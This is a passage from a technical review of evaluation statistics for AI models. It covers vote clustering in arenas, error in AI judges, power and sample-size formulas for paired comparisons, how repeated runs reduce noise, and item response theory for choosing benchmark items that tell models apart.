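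A few prompts are exceptions. According to *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), Arena's official analysis code keeps only some of the votes on the most repeated 0.1% of prompts. In a public file from August 2024, this reduced the number of votes from 1,799,991 to 1,670,250, so those prompts had received more than 7% of the votes.

Lee concludes that dependence between votes is negligible, but his test covers only prompts. It would miss the dependence between votes from a user who always prefers longer answers, and so repeatedly favors the same models, but types a new prompt each time. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, checks its results by resampling whole weeks of votes but cautions that this does not replace clustering by user.

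Heavy users are the main concern, because a cluster of m votes contains m(m − 1) pairs of related votes. If two models are compared using 1,000 votes, 900 from people who voted once and 100 from one person, an ICC of 0.1 gives a design effect of 2.0, so the votes are worth about 500 independent votes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* calls using the average cluster size a reasonable approximation, but here the average is 1.1 votes per user, which would give a design effect of only 1.01.

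Arenas keep changing the pair of models they show, so one person rarely casts 100 votes on the same pair. But a model's rating pools its votes against every opponent, and a user's tastes can affect all the votes they cast. Clustered standard errors can be computed for ratings too. *RankJudge* (2026) computes them for a Bradley-Terry model by adding up the prediction errors within each cluster before squaring the sums. Clustering by user requires data that identify which votes came from the same person.

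Lee also calculated the effect of a slight correlation among all the votes, as though they formed one cluster. Detecting a 55-to-45 preference with 90% power takes 1,051 independent votes. A correlation of 0.0001 raises this to 1,174. At 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 1,000. Lee presents this as a deliberately pessimistic case for arena votes, but it is more realistic when a single AI judge scores every item.

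### One judge for every item

If an AI judge is slightly too strict, it lowers every score it gives, and adding items doesn't correct this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors, which ignore uncertainty from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, were 40 to 60% too small across its demonstrations. Standard errors this small overstate the effective sample size, the number of independent observations the data are worth, by a factor of about 3 to 6.

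Messing's safety experiment used four models' responses to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. He dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses. Three AI judges rated each response under five wordings of the instructions and three temperature settings (which control randomness), with eight repeats, giving 50,760 ratings. He fitted a model that divides the variance of the overall safety rate among its sources. The choice of judges accounted for about 44% of the variance, differences between items within a hazard category for 21%, and disagreement between judges about particular items for 17%. Random variation between repeats contributed less than 0.5%.

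In a second experiment, on 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, Messing took the average over three judges and five wordings as the truth and counted how often a 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained it. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the interval kept narrowing around one judge's results.

Using several judges helps, but by less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 paper, applies Kish's formula to a panel of nine AI judges and finds them equivalent to about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.4 between their errors. In Messing's safety experiment, averaging over three judges cut the standard error by 38%.

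Messing's percentages are for average scores, so they don't apply directly to the gap between two models. A judge that is equally strict with A and B shifts both scores without changing the gap. Kaplan relies on this when he argues that a judge's blind spots cancel as long as they are the same before and after a model changes. They do not cancel if the judge prefers one model's style, and Messing's framework does not yet measure this favoritism.

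Messing does measure a similar interaction on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that models carry out through a computer's command line. Each model works through a harness, the software that passes its commands to the computer, and some models do relatively better with one harness than with another. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, and don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

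## How many items does a comparison need, and when do repeated answers help?

The discussion so far covers tests that have already been run. An evaluator planning a test has to decide what gap between the two models would matter, then work out how many items are needed to detect it. That number depends mainly on how often the models disagree. Running each item several times can sometimes replace extra items, but only up to a limit.

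### From a gap to a number of items

Suppose A's true lead is δ. The result is significant if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap varies around δ from one draw of items to the next, so if δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would reach significance only half the time. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time, so 80% power requires δ to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

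With N items, the paired standard error is √((d − δ²)/N). Setting δ equal to 2.80 times this and solving for N gives

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ²

The bracketed term squared is about 7.85. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, and the test needs about a third more items. The table gives rounded values of N for 80% power, and its last column gives the smallest difference detectable with 1,000 items.

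| Discordance rate | Items for a 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 3-point gap | 5-point gap | Smallest gap for 1,000 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,560 | 380 | impossible | impossible | 1.2 |
| 6% | 4,700 | 1,170 | 520 | 180 | 2.2 |
| 13% | 10,200 | 2,540 | 1,130 | 400 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 1,740 | 620 | 3.9 |

Two cells are impossible because the gap cannot exceed the discordance rate. The number of items needed roughly quadruples when the gap is halved, and roughly doubles when the discordance rate doubles and the gap stays the same.

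Disagreement between models can reduce the number of items a test needs. If A wins two thirds of the discordant items, the test needs about 70 of them, almost regardless of the discordance rate d. Collecting that many takes 1,170 items when d is 6%, but only about 580 when d is 12%. Disagreement increases the number of items needed when the discordant items split almost evenly, because the gap then stays small while the noise grows.

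Kotawala checked the formula on three pairs of open models by drawing the prescribed number of items from real results 1,000 times. McNemar's test was significant in 80 to 83% of the trials. With a fifth fewer items, it was significant in 69 to 72%.

The formula assumes independent items and a single comparison. If items are related, N must be multiplied by the design effect for the differences. The original calculation in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI models editing large programs, missed this. It counted pairs of results rather than tasks, and reached the required number by repeating each task. With 13 repeats per task, the design effect was between 2.4 and 12.4, so the 13 repeats gave about as much information as one to five independent pairs.

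Comparing many pairs requires a stricter significance threshold. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 AI agents, or 78 pairs, on predicting the results of laboratory experiments. It used a threshold of 0.05/78 for the strictest comparison to keep the chance of any false positive at 5%. With that threshold, 2.80 becomes 4.26, so a pair needs about 2.3 times as many tasks. Because the agents' scores are rank correlations rather than passes and fails, the standard deviation of the paired differences replaces √(d − δ²).

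### The smallest gap a test can detect

Usually the benchmark already exists and N is fixed. The minimum detectable effect is then approximately

δ ≈ 2.80 × √(d/N)

which leaves out the small δ² term. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies it to tests of 200 questions about long videos. Two ways of choosing which frames to show the model split 35 discordant items 18 to 17, so the minimum detectable effect was 8.3 points. Other comparisons, which changed the evidence given to the model, had discordance rates of only 2.5 to 7.5%, or minimum detectable effects of about 3 to 5 points. A 3.0-point gain there was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing frames, though both tests had the same number of questions.

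The formula fails when discordant items are scarce. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran coding models in different harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repair tasks. For 447 of the tasks and a discordance rate of 14%, the formula gives a minimum detectable gap of 4.9 points at 80% power, and Liu and Han's calculation for the exact test gives 5.2. For the 45 hardest tasks, the formula gives 14.4 points, which is impossible because the gap cannot exceed the discordance rate. No gap can reach 80% power on those 45 tasks, because the exact test needs at least six discordant items to find a significant difference and 45 tasks often produce fewer. Power is at most 62%, even if every discordant item favors the same harness.

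Researchers in language technology had this problem before chatbots. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card and colleagues argued that comparisons in the field were routinely underpowered. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), Wei, Kocmi and Federmann examined 4,004 comparisons of machine translation systems at Microsoft, each based on about 1,200 human ratings. In nine of the ten most-tested language pairs, the median difference between systems was smaller than the smallest difference the ratings could reliably detect. They concluded that most of the money went on comparisons that ended without a winner.

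### Power after the results are in

Calculating power from the observed gap cannot show whether a result was non-significant because the test was too small, since this power depends only on z. It is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 − |z|. A p-value of 0.05 therefore always corresponds to 50% power, 0.01 to 73%, and 0.23 to 22%. Every non-significant result has power below 50% by this calculation, whether the models are equal or the test was too small.

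Comparing the observed gap with the minimum detectable effect has the same defect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* says that for an effect already tested, this comparison "restates its p-value". The comparison only checks whether z exceeds 2.80 instead of 1.96. In the table of 1,000 items, A's 2-point lead is smaller than the minimum detectable effect of 2.2 points, yet it is significant, with a p-value of 0.01. This can happen because a test with 73% power for a 2-point gap will usually detect one.

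Kotawala acknowledges that the ratio between the actual number of items and the number needed to detect the observed gap is a function of z, but defends it as a guide to designing the next benchmark. That use is legitimate, and so is computing the minimum detectable effect from the observed discordance rate, because that rate measures the noise rather than the gap.

### A shortcut that halves the answer

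Kotawala also describes a mistaken calculation that gives half the required number of items. For example, if two models have true scores of 65% and 60%, and their results on the same items have a correlation of 0.30, the comparison needs 1,028 items for 80% power, but this calculation gives 514.

An evaluator who has only a calculator for unpaired tests might start from Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two percentages:

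h = 2 arcsin √0.65 − 2 arcsin √0.60 ≈ 0.103

Dividing 7.85 by h² gives 736. The evaluator then multiplies by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing, and gets 515.

The mistake is in the first step, where the figure of 736 allows for the variance of only one model's score. A gap between two models includes the variance of both, so the unpaired number should have been 1,471 per model. Multiplying that by 0.70 gives 1,030, which is almost exactly right. A test with 515 items would have about 51% power, so the evaluator would miss a real 5-point gap about half the time. It is safer to use the variance of the paired differences, d − δ², directly. Kotawala does not say how often published work contains this error.

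### Data noise and prediction noise

The formulas so far assume that each model answers each item once. If the evaluator ran the test again, prediction noise would make some discordant items disappear and others appear. Wang separates this noise from data noise.

Let aᵢ be the probability that A passes item i on a random run, and bᵢ the same probability for B. For pass-or-fail items, the variance of the difference splits into two parts:

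d − δ² = Var(aᵢ − bᵢ) + average of [aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) + bᵢ(1 − bᵢ)]

The first part, the data variance, is large if A is much better on some items and B on others, and zero if A's advantage is the same on every item. The second part, the prediction variance, comes from items that a model passes only some of the time.

Pairing reduces the data variance by cancelling the item difficulty that both models share. It does not reduce the prediction variance, because the random variation in A's answers to an item is independent of that in B's. Averaging K runs per item divides the prediction variance by K but does not change the data variance. Using both techniques therefore reduces both variances.

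Miller had already built this into the sample-size formula:

N = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here ω² is the data variance of the difference, σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' average prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are their numbers of runs per item. With one run per item for each model, this is the same formula as before.

In Miller's first example, the score on each item is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so there is no prediction noise. With ω² = 1/9, a test needs 969 items to detect a 3-point gap with 80% power, and Miller suggests new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The second example has 198 items and a prediction variance of 1/6 for each model. Running each item 10 times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

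Both examples contain a small error. Miller calculates ω² for two scores that each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, so it should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, not 1/9. With the correct value, the first test would need 727 items, and in the second, averaging repeated answers would reduce the minimum detectable effect from 12.9 to 6.8 points. More importantly, the second example assumes that the models disagree on over 40% of items in a single run. Real pairs rarely disagree that often, so the example makes averaging look more useful than it usually is.

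### How much of the noise is prediction noise?

Wang's all-pairs paired method computes the paired variance for every pair of models on a benchmark. When models answer each question several times, it also splits that variance into data variance and prediction variance. Wang plotted the results against accuracy, leaving out pairs that differed by more than five standard errors. The analysis used millions of answers from public leaderboards and controlled experiments.

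A naive split between data noise and prediction noise overstates the data noise when each item has only a few runs, because the item averages still contain prediction noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the naive estimate of the paired data variance from five runs had a typical relative error of 70%. Subtracting the leftover prediction variance reduces the error to an acceptable level.

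Prediction noise was usually the larger part. On MATH500, where Wang had about 1,000 answers per model to each question, the prediction standard error was about twice the data standard error, which makes the prediction variance about four times as large. Wang's full figures for the HumanEval example show the advantage of combining pairing with averaging:

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
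|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The last column gives the smallest observed gap that would be statistically significant. A test would detect a true gap of that size only about half the time, and the minimum detectable effect for 80% power is about 1.4 times as large.

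In Wang's other main example, two versions of a coding model, A and B, were trained from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), and their developers tested each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified as training went on. B scored higher throughout. In an unpaired bootstrap, the lead was indistinguishable from noise. A paired bootstrap with one answer per task gave a z of 1.7, still not significant. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, z rose to 3.5.

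That increase is about what we would expect, because the data standard error for this pair was about a sixth of the prediction standard error, so averaging five results should roughly double z. Averaging 36 would shrink the total standard error to about a quarter. The two versions shared most of their training, so the same tasks were hard for both, and pairing their results by task left little data noise.

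The example also shows when a training curve is good evidence. Every checkpoint is tested on the same questions, so the curve's fluctuations show only prediction noise. Developers often trust a new method if its curve stays above the old one's at every checkpoint. Wang considers this comparison invalid in principle but acceptable in practice when measurements show that prediction noise dominates.

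Lowering a model's temperature is a poor substitute for averaging repeated answers, because it can turn prediction noise into data noise, which averaging cannot reduce. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. In a simple example from Miller, a model's chances of passing true-or-false items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a data variance of 1/12. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1 and the data variance triples to 1/4.

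### A rule of thumb for the discordance rate

The sample-size formula requires a value for d before the test is run. Wang found that for typical pairs of models with similar scores, the paired variance is close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. This is the variance of a single model's score on one item. If the two models' answers were unrelated, the variance would be twice as large, so pairing typically removes about half of it.

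The rule has a simple theoretical explanation. Suppose both models have the same chance u of passing a given item and answer it independently. They then disagree with probability 2u(1 − u). Wang assumes that u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, a U-shaped curve in which most items are either very easy or very hard for models of this level. The average of 2u(1 − u) over that distribution equals p(1 − p). Because the models are equally good on every item in this idealized case, all the disagreement is prediction noise.

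For a benchmark of 500 items and models that score about 80%, the rule gives an expected discordance rate of 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, which is about 80 items. The standard error of the gap is √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 times that, or about 5 points. A lead becomes significant at about 3.5 points, when the discordant items split roughly 49 to 31. A 2-point lead, or a split of 45 to 35, has a p-value of about 0.26.

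Because the theory treats the two models as equals, the same rate should apply to two runs of one model. Reruns of recent agents differ much less often than that. In Liu and Han's tests, one model passed about 83% of tasks, and its reruns differed on 6 to 8%, while the rule gives 14%. Claude Opus 5 passed nearly 80% of the 45 hardest tasks, and its reruns differed on 4%, against 17% under the rule. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. The model got full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. On average, two of those runs differ on 1.6% of the tasks, while the rule gives 11%.

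The rule is therefore best for comparing separately trained models. For reruns, compressed copies and changes of harness, it tends to overestimate d, so a plan based on it will include more items than necessary. Wang mentions an exception in the other direction, on multiple-choice tests where the models score little better than guessing. Their answers are then nearly independent, and the variance is closer to 2p(1 − p). When the budget allows, a small pilot test of the actual pair is better than any rule.

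### When more runs stop helping

Two models can tie on an item in a single run even when their pass rates differ. Suppose A passes an item 90% of the time and B passes it 70% of the time. In one run each, both pass with probability 63% and both fail with probability 3%, so they tie about two thirds of the time. Over many runs, A's average on the item approaches 0.9 and B's approaches 0.7, a difference of about 0.2. The sign test is no longer suitable for these averages because it discards the sizes of the differences, so the analysis uses the paired standard error of the item averages.

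Averaging repeated answers doesn't help on an item that both models always pass or always fail. It also leaves the data variance unchanged, which limits how small the minimum detectable effect can get. The next table shows this effect for A and B on their 1,000 items under two assumptions about how much of the variance is prediction noise. The last column shows the result if the same number of answers came from new items instead.

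| Runs per item | 80% prediction noise (points) | 20% prediction noise (points) | One run each on new items instead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| No limit | 1.0 | 1.9 | – |

The first column of results uses the proportions that Wang found on MATH500. Even with those proportions, five runs give most of the possible gain. If prediction noise is only a fifth of the total, as it might be for a very consistent agent, repeats barely help.

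New items are always at least as good as repeats if they cost the same, but often they don't. Someone has to write and check a new programming problem, while another answer to an old one costs only computing time. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) works out the best compromise for measuring one model's score on coding problems:

best number of runs = 0.53 × √(cost of a new problem ÷ cost of one answer)

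Repeated runs become worthwhile once adding a new problem takes more resources than generating about 3.5 answers, and five runs per problem are best when it takes as much as about 88 answers. The constant 0.53 is the square root of the ratio of prediction variance to data variance, which was 0.28. That ratio is often much higher in a paired comparison, because pairing removes most of the data noise. With the MATH500 proportions the constant would be 2, so repeats are more worthwhile for comparing two models than for scoring one.

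When an unused item costs the same as a repeat, an evaluator should use the unused item first. Messing compared ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls. Making every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as first using up the available items and then varying the wording of the prompt. A uniform number of repeats is also not always best. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a budget between new tasks and repeated runs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than random sampling for 15 of 16 models, with a median reduction of 31%.

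*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) would have gained little from repeating its tests. It followed 27 independent series of harnesses, in each of which a model revised the harness it was running in. Score changes varied so much between series that the minimum detectable effect was about 6.5 points, and unlimited repeat tests of every harness would have lowered it only to about 5.9. Testing each harness ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000 to the cost. For about $85,000, the researchers could have run 126 series, enough to detect a change of about 3 points.

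A calculation based only on variation between runs can give false reassurance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that a coding agent's score typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. To detect a 2-point improvement with 80% power, an evaluator would need nine runs of each agent, or 15 for 95% power. These figures cover only prediction noise, so nine runs do not show that the improvement would carry over to new tasks. Reruns are still a useful check on a surprising result. In one run by Liu and Han, one harness scored 3.4 points below another, a significant difference. Over two runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

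Average pass rates also may not measure what matters to a user. Wang imagines two models, one that passes every question with 60% probability and one with 90%. If users run each model many times and take the most common answer, both will almost always be right. In another of Wang's examples, model A passes every question 10% of the time, while model B always passes half of the questions and never passes the rest. B has the higher average, at 50%, but if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers, as with formal proofs, A will eventually solve every question and B will still solve only half. And with enough runs, a model that passes every question 61% of the time will be statistically significantly better than one that passes 60% of the time, even if users wouldn't notice the difference.

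An evaluator who has run out of both items and useful repeats can add results from other benchmarks. Averaging the raw scores works badly because noise from a small test can hide the result of a large one. Wang suggests adding the z-values and dividing by the square root of their number. If model A leads with a z of 1.2 on each of three separate benchmarks, no single result is significant, but the combined z is 3.6/√3, or about 2.1, which is significant.

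### Do very hard items excuse a small test?

Many tests of AI agents are small; Terminal-Bench, for example, had fewer than 100 tasks when Wang wrote. One defense of small tests is that their tasks are too hard to pass by luck, so each success is stronger evidence of ability than a right answer on a multiple-choice test. In the extreme case, solving one important open problem is enough to prove a model's ability.

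Wang accepts the extreme case but not the general defense. If success on an item would be that remarkable, the evaluator should expect both models to fail, and that tie provides no evidence about which is better. If the models pass such items fairly often, success is not so remarkable, and the usual statistics apply. The sign test checks whether the results could have come from a mixture that picks A's answer or B's at random for each task. The results of such a mixture vary even when both agents are competent, so the test does not depend on guessing.

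One solved problem is enough to show that a model can do something. To show that it is better than another model, the evaluator also needs to know that the other model would have failed, and a single failed run is weak evidence of that. Even if A solves three very hard problems and B solves none, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.25.

Wang suggests that small, hard tests should collect more information from each item than a pass or a fail. An interviewer can learn a lot from one difficult problem by watching how the candidate approaches it, whereas a typical agent benchmark reduces hours of work to a single bit.

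## Which test items tell models apart?

The sample-size formulas treat items as interchangeable draws, but some items separate models far better than others. Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological tests, have worked on this problem for decades because an exam full of badly chosen questions cannot rank students. Their methods need results from many test takers, so applying them to an AI benchmark requires item-by-item scores from a pool of models, not just the two being compared.

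### Correlation with the total score

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) defines item discrimination in classical test theory as the correlation between test takers' scores on one item and their scores on the whole test. Suppose six models score 90%, 86%, 82%, 78%, 74% and 70% on a benchmark. An item that the top three pass and the bottom three fail has a correlation of 0.88 with the total. If only the best and worst models pass, the correlation is 0, and if only the bottom three pass, it is −0.88. If all six pass, the correlation is undefined because the item's scores do not vary. Since the item is part of the total, analysts often correlate it with the score on the remaining items instead.

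This calculation is easy once the data exist. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a collection of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items, and argues that anyone who publishes benchmark results should routinely release such data. Judging items by their text is no substitute for response data. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), language models struggled to estimate how well reading questions separate stronger students from weaker ones.

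### Ability, difficulty and slope

Item response theory (IRT) replaces the correlation with a formula for the chance that a particular model passes a particular item. Its two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's **ability**, a position on a scale that analysts usually fix by giving the pool an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's **difficulty**, b, is the ability at which a model passes half the time. The item's **discrimination**, a, determines the curve's slope, which is a/4 where θ equals b. With a = 1.5, an extra 0.1 of ability there adds nearly 4 percentage points to the chance of passing. With a = 0, every model has the same chance.

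The slope a depends on the unit of ability. If an analyst fits the same items to a pool whose abilities are twice as spread out, the unit doubles and so does every slope. A slope of 1.5 in one study is therefore not comparable with a slope of 1.5 in another.

Two extensions matter for benchmarks. The three-parameter model adds a floor on the probability of passing, because even a very weak model passes a four-option question about a quarter of the time by guessing. The four-parameter model also adds a ceiling, for items that even very strong models sometimes fail.

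### How much one item reveals

Let x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The log-likelihood of a single result is x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P). P rises with θ at the rate aP(1 − P), so the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ simplifies to a(x − P). This derivative averages zero at the true ability, and its variance is the **item information**:

I = a²P(1 − P)

The factor P(1 − P) is the variance of x. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total.

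The table applies the formula to an item with a = 1.5 and to a steeper one with a = 3. The information values are the same for a model below the item's difficulty as for one equally far above it.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of passing (a = 1.5) | Information (a = 1.5) | Chance that two such models disagree (a = 1.5) | Information (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 50% | 2.25 |
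| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 30% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 9% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.024 | 2% | 0.001 |

For a model three units above the first item's difficulty, 23 such items provide as much information as one item at the model's own level. The standard error of the model's estimated ability is 0.13 with 100 items at its level and 0.64 with 100 items three units too easy. The steeper item is four times as informative at its own difficulty but much less informative than the first item two or three units away, so a steep slope helps only if the item's difficulty is close to the models' abilities.

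### How often models disagree, and who wins

Two models disagree on an item with probability P_A(1 − P_B) + P_B(1 − P_A). For two models of equal ability, this is 2P(1 − P), so an item's information is a²/2 times the chance that they disagree on it. When an item is far below both models' ability, P_A and P_B are both close to 1, so the models nearly always tie.

The 2PL model also gives the odds that A, rather than B, wins a discordant item:

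P_A(1 − P_B) / (P_B(1 − P_A)) = e^(a(θ_A − θ_B))

Difficulty has cancelled out. It affects how often the models disagree, but when they do, A's chance of winning depends only on the slope and the ability gap. If the slope a is 1.5 and A leads by 0.46 units, A wins two thirds of the discordant items, so 80% power takes about 70 of them, as before. If a is 0.3, A wins only 53%, and the same power takes about 1,600 discordant items. Items with a low slope therefore do little to tell the models apart, even if the models often disagree on them.

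### Easy, hard, noisy and miskeyed items

An item can fail to discriminate for four reasons, which call for different remedies:

| Item | Pattern in the pool | Effect on a paired test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | Nearly all models pass | Ties | Skip it in repeat runs, or replace it with a harder item |
| Too hard | Nearly all models fail | Ties, or noise if models guess | Check the key, then keep it for stronger models |
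| Noisy | Weak and strong models pass about equally often | Discordant items that split evenly | Run it several times, look for ambiguity, then repair or remove it |
| Wrong answer key | Strong models fail more often than weak ones | Discordant items that favor the weaker model | Correct the key and rescore |

Noisy items weaken a comparison more than saturated ones. Saturated items only add ties, which leave A's z at 2.6. But suppose the benchmark of 1,000 items gains 200 four-option questions so hard that both models guess. On about 75 of them, exactly one model is right, and these split evenly between the models on average. A's lead of 20 now comes from 135 discordant items, and z falls to 1.7. Multiple-choice items that are too hard are often noisy because models guess on them.

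Wrong answer keys are even worse, because they count against the better model. If six of B's 20 wins come from wrong keys, and A gave the right answer each time, correcting the keys changes the split to 46 wins for A and 14 for B, and raises z to 4.1.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. They first set aside 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer. The models were right on most of these, and safety questions made up a large share. Land and Bikel separately examined the items that every model failed, since their keys may be wrong.

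They fitted two curves to each remaining item. The first assumes that a sufficiently strong model is certain to agree with the key, and the second that it is certain to disagree. They ranked the items by how much better the second curve fitted the results. Of the 200 highest-ranked items, 95% had wrong keys. Ranking items by the lowest slope in a 2PL model was less precise, at 72.5%, probably because noise also flattens the slope. In one flagged item, about business etiquette in Japan, the answer keyed as correct was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

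Those precision figures rest on verdicts by GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgments of several strong models. The check is not fully independent, because strong models' disagreement with a key is used both to flag the key and to help confirm that it is wrong. Still, hand inspection found recurring causes, such as errors copied from older benchmarks and questions with no single best answer. A wrong key can also raise the score of a model that shares its error. One leading reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel think the items may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

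### Many items are too easy for the strongest models

In *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), Zhou, Huang and colleagues fitted a four-parameter model to the results of 12 language models on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. The highest item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the strongest models had abilities well above 3.0. At a slope of 1.5, an item two units below a model's ability provides less than a fifth of its maximum information.

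They then tested whether a smaller set of items would rank the models better, using human votes from two arenas as the reference. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the weaker models excluded, all 41,871 items gave a τ of 0.24, while the 1,000 items with the most information gave 0.90.

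The improvement is less certain than it looks. The reported values match a ranking of seven models in which the number of pairs in the expected order rose from 13 to 20 out of 21. When the weaker models were included, selection put only one more pair out of 45 in the expected order. Estimating four parameters for an item from 12 results is also very uncertain, even with the neural network that Zhou and colleagues used to stabilize the estimates. The effect of choosing the 1,000 steepest items is more dependable: the strong models ended up with practically identical scores. Those items separate weak models from strong ones, and a model well above their difficulty passes nearly all of them.

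Even a very hard test can give little information about the best models. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested a range of current models on the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. They removed models with many missing answers, then 85 questions that every remaining model failed, which left 29 models and 428 questions. The average pass rate was only 17%, yet the questions' total information peaked at an ability of −0.35 and dropped sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were.

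The location of that peak is uncertain. With only 29 models, between 14% and 26% of the slopes were so steep that Sharma and colleagues capped them at 5, and the peak moved when they restarted the fit from different values. The 85 discarded questions could also become informative as models improve, so the full set may distinguish stronger models better than the curve implies.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, used a far larger pool of 6,544 model entries from two public leaderboards. They fitted a separate 2PL model to each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The slope was zero for 5 of 193 items in high school government and politics, 121 of 270 in high school mathematics, and 58 of 100 in college mathematics. The mathematics items with a positive slope were also among the hardest for this pool. Deleting the zero-slope items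 would therefore be rash, because many of them may be sound questions that were too hard for most of the models.

### Shorter tests and adaptive tests

If most items provide little information about a given model, a well-chosen short test could replace a long one. *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to leaderboards, using the four-parameter ceiling to filter out items that seemed impossible to solve. tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) combined IRT with clustering to pick about 100 items per benchmark and estimate the full score from them.

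A fixed short test suits some models better than others, so an adaptive test gives each model its own items. It starts from a rough estimate of the model's ability, gives the item that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built such a test with 2PL models fitted to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They applied it to 61 to 94 training checkpoints from each of six other language models.

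They judged the results by rank distance and variation. Rank distance measures how far apart a model's ranks are on two benchmarks of the same skill. Variation measures how much a training curve jumps between checkpoints, relative to its overall rise. Lower values are better for both.

| Items | Choice of items and score | Rank distance | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random, average score | 20.0 | 29.0 |
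| 10 | Random, IRT ability | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| 10 | Adaptive, IRT ability | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 500 | Random, average score | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| 500 | Random, IRT ability | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 500 | Adaptive, IRT ability | 8.3 | 4.9 |

On very short tests, the IRT score and adaptive item selection both help. With 500 items, they improve rank distance by less than one place, and most of that gain comes from the IRT score. Adaptive selection still halves the variation, but a smooth training curve shows only that results are stable from one checkpoint to the next. Rank distance is better evidence that the test measures the intended skill.

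The same comparison included tinyBenchmarks, whose 100 items gave a rank distance of 9.8, compared with 16.9 for 100 random items. However, their variation was higher, at 30.5 compared with 19.8. A fixed subset can therefore rank models well and still produce a jumpy training curve.

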